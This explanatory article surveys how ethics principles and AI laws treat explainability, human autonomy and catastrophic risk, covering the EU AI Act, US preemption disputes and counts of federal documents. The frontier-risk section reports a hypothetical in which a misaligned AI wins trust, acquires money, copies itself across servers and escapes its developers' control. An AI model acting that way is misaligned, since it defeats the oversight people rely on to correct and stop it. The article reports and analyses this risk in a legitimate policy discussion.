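# Explainability, human autonomy and catastrophic risk in AI legislation

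## Ethics principles and the forms they take in law

AI law is the set of statutes and regulations that govern how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The field is young, and the European Union's AI Act, which covers many kinds of system across the economy, entered into force only in August 2024. Ethics statements came first. From about 2016, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published lists of principles that AI ought to respect, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human autonomy. Most are soft law, which means that nobody can enforce them in court. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, makes the common complaint that many are too abstract to guide the people who build systems.

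To turn an ethics principle into law, a legislature has to write it into a bill and then pass the bill, which makes it a statute. Some principles become law more often than others, and some do so in a much weaker form than the ethics statements suggest.

### Where the list of principles comes from

Much of the vocabulary of AI ethics comes from medicine. Bioethicists work with four principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy and justice. In 2018 AI4People, a European initiative whose scientific committee was chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, compared six prominent statements on AI. It found 47 principles in them, nearly all of which fitted under those four headings. All six also included a demand, under various names, that people should be able to understand how AI systems work and hold someone accountable for it. This demand did not fit, so AI4People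 made it a fifth principle, called explicability.

The meaning of autonomy changed when the principle was carried over from medicine to AI. Patients usually lose autonomy involuntarily, through illness or incapacity, whereas people who use AI deliberately hand over some of their decisions. AI4People therefore treated autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back later. Four of the six statements named the principle explicitly.

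Governments and international bodies then issued their own lists, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* compiles more than a dozen of them. Fairness or non-discrimination appears in almost every one. Human oversight appears less consistently. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines open with "human agency and oversight", but none of the five principles in the United Kingdom's 2023 framework concerns human control. No list has a principle on catastrophic risk. The closest is a 2023 Brazilian bill's principle on preventing and mitigating "systemic risks".

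### What the terms mean

The differences between explainability, interpretability and transparency matter a great deal for legal purposes, though writers on AI ethics often use the terms interchangeably.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a person the reasons for an AI system's output in terms that person can use. Interpretability is how well people who inspect a model can understand its internal workings. A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or hand over information about a system or its developer, which need not include the reasons for any output. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income has an explanation. An engineer who can trace how the network computed the score has interpretability, which may be of no use to the applicant. A bank that posts a notice about the model with its accuracy figures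 has made a disclosure, but the applicant still does not know why she was refused.

Human autonomy means people's ability to make their own choices and keep control of decisions that affect them, including control over AI systems. Three senses hide in that definition:

- Having a say in decisions about oneself. This matters most for consequential decisions, those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as one on a job, a loan or housing.
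- Freedom from manipulation, for example by a system that exploits a user's weaknesses to steer what he buys or believes.
- Human control of AI systems. The usual means is human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can monitor, override or stop a system.

Human control over an AI system and a person's say in her own case protect different people. A stop button gives power to the operator but not to the loan applicant, so a law can do a lot for human control without giving the applicant any say in the decision about her.

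Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system will cause mass casualties or very large damage, through misuse or through loss of human control. Each law sets its own threshold for how many deaths or how much damage counts. Laws that address this risk mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They usually identify these models by a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which the duties apply, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Loss of control also concerns human autonomy, because a system that nobody can stop is a failure of human oversight, whatever the scale of the harm.

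### How often the guidelines mention each principle

Three surveys of AI ethics statements give a baseline from before the first general AI statutes. In the largest, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents up to April 2019 and coded the principles in each. Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of them, and the search favoured English. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Freedom and autonomy ranked seventh, appearing in 34.

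In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) used a smaller sample of 22 guidelines and a stricter test. He counted a topic only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, unless the whole document was so short that it only mentioned topics briefly. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) studied 36 prominent documents and grouped their contents into eight themes. Wörsdörfer restates the share of documents that covered each theme. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36.

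| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Hagendorff, 22 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Privacy | 56% | 82% | 97% |
| Transparency, with explainability | 87% | counted separately | 94% |
| Transparency or openness alone | – | 73% | – |
| Explainability or interpretability alone | – | 45% | – |
| Human oversight or control | – | 55% | 69% |
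| Human autonomy | 40% | 32% | – |

The order in this table is more reliable than the percentages. A further review by Attard-Frost and colleagues, which Wörsdörfer also cites, found fairness themes in only 20 of 47 guidelines, so the share for fairness ranges from 43% to 100% depending on the sample and on what the coders accept as a mention. Hagendorff's sample also includes four annual reports from one institute, AI Now, and two versions of the same IEEE text, so its documents are not independent of each other. But human control appears much less often than fairness in every survey that measured both, and this gap existed before any legislature had passed a general AI law.

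The consensus in the transparency row is partly a consensus on a word. Jobin and colleagues put eight codes under that heading, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, so a company that promised to publish its data sources and one that promised to give each customer reasons both counted as favouring transparency. When Hagendorff split the category, explainability, even combined with interpretability, appeared in only 10 of 22 guidelines.

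Jobin and colleagues filed "challenge", "remedy" and "redress" under justice and fairness, although being able to contest a decision is a large part of having a say in it. Their 40% figure for autonomy, which is based on codes such as consent, choice and self-determination, therefore understates support for autonomy in the sense of having a say in decisions. Fjeld's theme of human control includes human review of automated decisions and the ability to opt out of them, which partly explains why its share is higher.

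Catastrophic risk has no row because none of the surveys listed it as a separate category. Jobin and colleagues found that in documents on avoiding harm, harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm, with some mention of cyberwarfare and malicious hacking. The nearest topic in Hagendorff's table combines dual use (civilian technology with military or criminal uses), the military and an AI arms race, and it appears in 8 of 22 guidelines. Hagendorff overstated the case when he wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is absent from the guidelines. His own sample includes OpenAI's charter, which is about artificial general intelligence from its first lines, and the Asilomar principles of 2017, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". He could fairly have said that the topic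 was rare and that the documents raising it came from a small circle.

Hagendorff (2019) also changed his judgement of the omission between versions of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. In the preprint, which covered 21 guidelines, he called their silence on existential threats the most striking gap. In the published version, he listed general intelligence among the omissions that "can be justified", because the technology was purely speculative, but he allowed that guidelines could discuss it as a possible reason to prohibit some research.

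Hagendorff argues that the most popular principles are those for which engineers have technical fixes, such as software that measures bias. This explanation fits fairness and privacy but fits explainability poorly. He lists explainability among the values that are easiest to express mathematically, yet fewer than half of the guidelines he reviewed include it.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) classifies AI systems by risk and imposes heavier duties on riskier ones. It applies to providers, who develop systems and put them on the EU market, to deployers, who use them in their work, and to importers and distributors.

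The top tier consists of prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. The next tier consists of high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of a product, such as a medical device or a machine, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content.

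The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind many different products. Their providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

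The Act's duties begin in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed some of the start dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated it from a larger package and sped up its passage so that the new deadlines would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The regulation took effect six days before that date.

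| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, with one exception |
| Two new prohibitions | – | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

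The exception in Article 50 gives providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark synthetic content. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, stresses that the other transparency duties are not delayed. The new prohibitions cover non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers.

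The Act's structure and risk-based approach formally remain intact, as Fazlioglu concludes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but the delay affects some principles more than others. The duty to make human oversight possible is one of the high-risk rules and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties on general-purpose models, which include the Act's main provisions on large-scale risk, already apply.

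### From a mention to an enforceable rule

A statute can state an ethics principle without requiring anyone to do anything. Legislatures usually give a principle one of seven legal forms, ranging roughly from weakest to strongest. EU law has an example of each form for human autonomy.

1. A mention in a preamble. EU regulations begin with recitals, which help courts to interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to the expert group's ethics guidelines, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes, and so brings in "human agency and oversight".
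2. A mandated study. Article 112, in the version of 2024, tells the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices, manipulation included, needs to change. Companies can carry on as before unless lawmakers act on the answer.
3. A disclosure duty. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The user can then choose to leave, but has no power over what the system does.
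4. An individual right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to consequential decisions that a machine takes alone. There are exceptions, and in the main ones the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. A right of this kind helps those who know about it and have the time to use it.
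5. A duty on developers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can monitor, override and stop them. The duty holds whether or not anyone complains.
6. A prohibition. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.
7. Enforcement powers. For a breach of Article 5, authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the oversight duty the ceiling is €15 million or 3%.

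The order is only a rough guide. Enforcement powers work through the other forms, and a disclosure duty with heavy fines may change more behaviour than a prohibition that no regulator has the staff to enforce. Scope matters too, because the ban on manipulation is near the top of the scale but does not cover systems that steer people without significant harm, which may exempt most commercial persuasion. Forms can also change after enactment. The package from which lawmakers took the Omnibus includes amendments to the GDPR, which White & Case describes as still under negotiation.

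In the United States, these forms appear at both the federal and state levels. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so federal agencies apply older laws on consumer protection, credit and civil rights to AI, and presidents direct the agencies by executive order. The states write most of the AI rules that bind private companies, and those rules stand unless federal law displaces them (preemption). As a result, a lender can owe an applicant an additional explanation in one state but not in another.

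## Three views of what AI law should cover

Most people who argue about AI law agree that AI systems should be fair and safe, but they disagree about which harms need new statutes and who should write them. Supporters of the frontier-risk view think lawmakers focus too much on familiar harms and leave the most advanced systems largely ungoverned. Supporters of the present-harms view put discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of data first, because people suffer from them now. Supporters of the general-law view think existing law already deals with most harms, so legislatures, especially US state legislatures, should pass few AI-specific statutes. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

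### The frontier-risk view

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) set out the case most fully in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The paper has 25 authors, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They argue that companies are racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and that developers cannot yet specify those goals reliably. The signal used in training captures only part of what developers want, and the training data never covers every situation. A capable system with the wrong goal might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers or exploit flaws in other software, and its developers might be unable to stop it. People could also give up control without a struggle. If machines decide faster and more cheaply than people, a company that pays staff to check their decisions may lose out to one that does not.

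"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" concluded that governance plans "barely address autonomous systems". Many existing measures were voluntary or applied in few countries, and they often left out military systems and models still in development.

The main legal proposal from Bengio and colleagues shifts the burden of proof to developers. Safety tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot show that a model lacks it, because the model may perform differently in another setting or after further training. They would therefore require developers of frontier models to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that their plans keep the risk within limits set by the government. Aviation and medical-device companies already do this. Strict duties would start automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed, so someone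 who doubts the forecasts could still accept the law. Bengio and colleagues also say governments should be ready to license or halt the development of systems that might escape human control.

The paper argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, but it gives no probability for a catastrophe and says that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop. Its conclusion therefore depends on early preparation doing fairly little harm, which supporters of the general-law view deny. Its account of governance dates from May 2024, before the EU AI Act entered into force and before any US state had passed a statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

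The complaint has continued since those changes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought a federal draft of June 2026 did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November midterm elections, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting and liability rules. The group also called for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which goes well beyond disclosure.

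### The present-harms view

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

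They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and passed over existing harms. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. The people harmed included immigrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, they said. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

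The practical argument for this order of priorities is that when a harm has already happened, legislators can hear from the victims, find out who caused it and later check whether a rule reduced it. They can't do this for an event that has never occurred. DAIR adds an argument about blame: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Describing a machine as having its own aims makes it easier for a company to avoid responsibility for the consequences of its choices.

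The reply unfairly says that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. It lists synthetic media among those harms, but it had just praised the letter for recommending watermarks to identify such media.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reach similar priorities for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If that is right, they argue, entrenched bias, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophe, and society should prepare for catastrophe mainly by strengthening its defences. Their ranking of these risks, like that of Bengio and colleagues, depends on a forecast, although the case for acting on documented harms does not.

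State legislatures show little sign that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) counted 69 AI consumer-protection laws that 28 states enacted between 2023 and 2025. The letter did not stop states from passing such laws, though nobody can say how many they would have passed without it.

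Present-harms advocates have a more concrete worry that Congress might pass a law on catastrophic risk and, in exchange, cancel state laws on everything else. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project says the June draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws".

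### The general-law view

A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Hayden rejects much of the White House's case against state laws, but he agrees that every state already prohibits discrimination and that laws on algorithmic discrimination at best repeat the prohibition. General law also needs no definition of AI, so it does not go out of date when the technology changes.

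The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (March 2026) advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would instead handle AI in their own sectors and rely on industry-led standards, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

President Trump had made the case against state AI laws three months earlier in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He also accused states of making companies build ideological bias into models. His example was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce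 false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The Colorado example is a prediction, because the law had not yet forced any company to do anything. Legislators had postponed its enforcement until June 2026.

The patchwork argument is stronger, but its supporters inflate the numbers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of 1,200 bills. Hayden found that of 276 state laws on AI enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33, in 12 states, placed specific rules on developers or deployers. Many of the others set budgets or governed the state's own use of AI. A company that sells nationwide has to obey a strict state even if 38 others have no such rules, so this count does not show that the burden is small. But the patchwork argument depends on state laws contradicting each other, and following one strict state's rules is a different problem from following 50 contradictory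 sets.

At a Washington debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, complained that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict keeping the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This conflict is real, but it comes from online safety laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes an estimate by CCIA's economist that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which he assumed rather than measured.

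General law mostly works after the harm, and it depends on someone noticing and proving a violation. The executive order addresses neither weakness. An applicant who does not know that a model scored her has little reason to suspect discrimination. The threat of a lawsuit is also a poor safeguard against an event that could kill thousands of people or bankrupt the company responsible. Bengio and colleagues also want to hold developers liable, but in combination with checks before deployment.

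### Federal preemption since 2025

The federal government normally needs a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises, to displace state law. Congress has not passed such a statute for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces most of the attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
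| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Negotiators left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and funding conditions, but no power to repeal state laws |
| 20 March 2026 | White House recommendations to Congress | No statute |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with a three-year freeze | A narrower bill followed |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal to declare some state laws preempted | Still a proposal |
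| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Not passed; one sponsor is rewriting it |

To put pressure on states, the executive order told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states that have them part of their federal broadband money. It also asked the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers, which federal law forbids, if it alters an accurate answer to comply with state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC told the FTC that the agency also lacks this authority.

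In May 2026, facing unresolved suits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a version built mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may well have contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had been asking legislators to rework the act since he signed it. In Utah, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026, calling a Republican's frontier safety bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

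Proposals in Congress have become narrower. The June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

The sponsors' next version was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate businesses that use AI through civil rights and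 privacy law. This addresses much of Haworth's objection to the June draft.

Three details of section 9 could still cause trouble:

- It has no expiry date, whereas the freeze in the June draft would have lasted three years.
- It would take effect on enactment, but developers would have at least a year to publish the safety frameworks that the federal act requires. State duties could therefore lapse before the federal ones began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked for state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.
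- The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly limit them to catastrophic ones. A court could read it to block a state from making chatbot developers report, for example, self-harm among adult users.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December. The present bill lapses when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and less than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. A federal floor will therefore need Republican votes, and Trump's signature unless many Republicans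 vote to override him. Until a federal law passes, state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down.

### Where the views agree

The frontier-risk and present-harms camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. Bengio and colleagues name discrimination and misinformation as harms that are already evident, and they write of present and future risks that "this is not a question of either/or." They think the two kinds of risk often share causes and remedies. DAIR and Bengio's group both place responsibility for safety on the companies that build AI systems and want them held accountable for the results, but only Bengio's group would make developers demonstrate safety in advance. Both groups also ask for more disclosure. DAIR wants companies to publish their training data and model designs, while Bengio's group wants auditors to have deep access to the models themselves.

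Some people who want both kinds of law would divide the work between the federal government and the states. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, said in the December debate that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Hayden accepts federal preemption if it is narrow and lets states give children and consumers stronger protection.

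The Trump administration makes exceptions to its own position. Its executive order exempts child safety laws and states' own use of AI from the preemption it seeks from Congress. The March recommendations also exempt fraud and consumer-protection laws, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The consumer exception could be very large, since many state AI laws are consumer-protection laws. Shortly before the June draft, Trump also signed an order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reports. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

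None of the three camps makes explainability its main demand. Bengio's group treats understanding a model's inner workings as an unsolved research problem. The disclosures DAIR wants would show the public how a company built a model, but not why the model gave a rejected loan applicant a bad score. The executive order treats some disclosure duties as possible violations of free speech. Human autonomy has more support, but the camps mean different things by it. The frontier-risk camp wants people to keep control of AI systems, while DAIR wants the people affected by those systems to have a say in how companies build and use them.

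### What the disagreement depends on

Part of the dispute is about what the law covers now. If the frontier-risk view is right, provisions on catastrophic risk should be rarer or weaker than those on fairness and privacy. If the general-law view is right, many AI statutes should repeat duties companies already had. Counts of legislation can test the first claim if they distinguish passing mentions from enforceable duties. Testing the second requires comparing each AI statute with the older law on the same subject.

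A law can also fail to prevent a harm it covers. DAIR's programme depends on companies behaving better when they have to publish what they do. Rules on human oversight work only if the person in charge notices a bad output and overrules it. If readers ignore the disclosures and reviewers approve whatever the machine recommends, a long list of such statutes protects fewer people than it appears to.

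The test for frontier laws is whether they cover the dangers that Bengio's group describes, which include models still in development, military systems and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would cover a developer's internal use of its models and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would leave out most American military use.

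Finally, people can agree that a gap exists but disagree about whether it matters. Supporters of the general-law view can argue that the lack of an AI statute on lending is harmless if civil rights law already gives applicants a remedy they can use in practice. That argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because a remedy after the event comes too late. Whether the gap matters then depends on how likely the event is and how much it would cost to guard against it.

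## What counts of bills and laws show

A common complaint about AI law is that legislators focus on discrimination and privacy and neglect explainability, human autonomy and catastrophic risk. If that is right, discrimination and privacy should appear in more bills and laws than the other three subjects, and in more detail.

The most useful check so far is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which covers 684 US federal documents, including bills, statutes, regulations and executive orders. Each document's latest major step, such as its introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, so the count misses federal proposals from later in 2026, including the FRONTIER Act.

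### How the federal count works

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive aims to hold every federal bill, statute and regulation since 2020 that deals directly with AI, along with executive orders and the more prominent agency documents. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains that screeners reject a bill if it mentions AI only in background text, such as the findings that often open a bill in Congress.

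The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, score each document on 24 risks. The scale has three points:

- 1 (no coverage): the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 (minimal coverage): it gives the risk a few sentences at most and describes no specific measure against it.
- 3 (good coverage): it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

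Hung and colleagues calculate two figures from these scores. Breadth of coverage is the share of all documents that mention a risk, meaning they score 2 or 3 for it. Depth of coverage is the share of those documents that score 3.

For privacy, the model gave 136 documents a 2 and 48 a 3. So 184 of the 684 documents mention privacy, a breadth of 27%, and 48 of those 184 cover it in detail, a depth of 26%. For lack of transparency or interpretability, 91 documents scored 2 and 72 scored 3, so 163 mention it, for a breadth of 24% and a depth of 44%. Slightly fewer documents mention transparency than privacy, but 50% more cover it in detail.

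| Risk | Mentions | Good coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 184 | 48 | 27% | 26% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 | 24% | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 | 13% | 43% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 | 9% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 6% | 26% |

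"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own aims. "AI pursuing its own goals" means misaligned systems, which act against the aims of the people who build or use them.

On these figures, the complaint is about half right. Loss of human agency and misaligned AI get less attention than privacy or discrimination, and only about a quarter of the documents that mention them give any detail on what to do about them. But transparency and interpretability get good coverage in more documents than privacy does, and in nearly twice as many as discrimination does. Dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks each appear in more documents than discrimination, and each gets good coverage in more, though for dangerous capabilities the difference is only three documents.

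Privacy and discrimination also differ in how deeply documents cover them, although critics tend to mention them together. Across all 24 risks, the model recorded 2,628 mentions and 796 cases of good coverage, an average depth of 30%. Privacy falls below that average and discrimination well above it. A typical federal document on privacy mentions the problem but proposes nothing specific. Fewer documents raise discrimination, but a larger share of them propose something specific.

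Literal crowding out is also hard to see. The average document mentions almost four of the 24 risks, so a bill that discusses privacy still has room for other subjects. But legislators' time is limited, and a party that spends it on a privacy bill may drop a bill on something else. A count of finished documents would not include the dropped bill.

Security flaws in AI systems are the most frequently mentioned risk, with 332 mentions. Unreliable performance (261) and the race between developers or countries (251) also rank above privacy. Social and economic risks are at the bottom of the list. Concentration of power appears in 21 documents, only one of which covers it well, and none of the 16 documents that mention the devaluation of human work covers it well. Misaligned AI is also near the bottom, with 38 documents, the same number as environmental harm and exposure to toxic content. But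 17 documents cover toxic content well, compared with 10 for misaligned AI and 2 for environmental harm.

### How the categories affect the result

The ranking depends partly on where the 24 categories begin and end. Fairness is split between two categories, the 87 documents on discrimination and 84 that mention systems performing worse for some groups than for others. Hung and colleagues do not publish the overlap, so the number of documents that mention at least one of these subjects could be from 87 to 171. It is probably closer to 87, because a bill on biased systems has reason to mention both. Catastrophic risk is spread across at least three categories (dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and misaligned AI), with a combined total between 123 and 273. Catastrophic risk probably appears in more documents than fairness, but the two ranges overlap, so the published figures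 do not prove it.

The transparency category has the opposite problem: it combines things that should be separate. Its description is about the difficulty of understanding or explaining how a system reaches decisions, but its name covers transparency of any kind. A bill that makes developers publish test results and a bill that entitles rejected loan applicants to reasons could both score 3. Most surveys of ethics guidelines have the same weakness. The 72 documents are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many deal with explainability in detail, and the complaint could still be right about explanations even if it is wrong about transparency in general.

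The count for human autonomy is probably too low. The scoring rules require a document to address the risk itself, and human oversight is a remedy, so a bill that requires an official to approve every automated decision should not count if it never mentions people losing agency. Documents about manipulation also fall mostly under other categories, including disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (130 mentions, 50 cases of good coverage) and overreliance on AI (82 mentions, 24 cases of good coverage). Few of these documents are likely to be about autonomy as such, but a bill against AI propaganda does protect people's ability to make up their own minds. The 64 mentions of human autonomy do show that federal documents rarely name the loss of human agency as a problem.

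The category for cyberattacks and weapons needs separate checking because the paper's appendix mistakenly swaps its description with the one for fraud and scams. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 24 risks and prints the description of cyber weapons and bioweapons under the cyberattack heading, where it belongs.

The figures for each heading are the same in the appendix and the main text of Hung and colleagues' paper, so the swap may be only a typesetting mistake. If the language model also used the swapped descriptions, the true figures for cyberattacks and weapons would be those printed for fraud, 160 mentions and 62 cases of good coverage. Either way, the figures for cyberattacks and weapons are higher than those for discrimination.

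### Bills, statutes and the government's own AI

Hung and colleagues count bills, which bind nobody, together with statutes. They are open about this and describe the result as a measure of "documentary attention". But it means that all 40 documents with good coverage of dangerous capabilities could, in principle, be bills that Congress never passed. The paper gives only combined totals, although AGORA records whether each document is proposed, enacted or defunct, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers an online chart that users can filter by status.

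Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the enacted laws in the collection deal with narrower matters. A section of a flood-monitoring act sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible topic. The Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act provides AI training for officials who buy equipment for the government. Neither law limits what a company may do with AI. Hung and colleagues mention both to show how slowly bills become law. The first took 664 days from proposal to enactment, and the second took 445.

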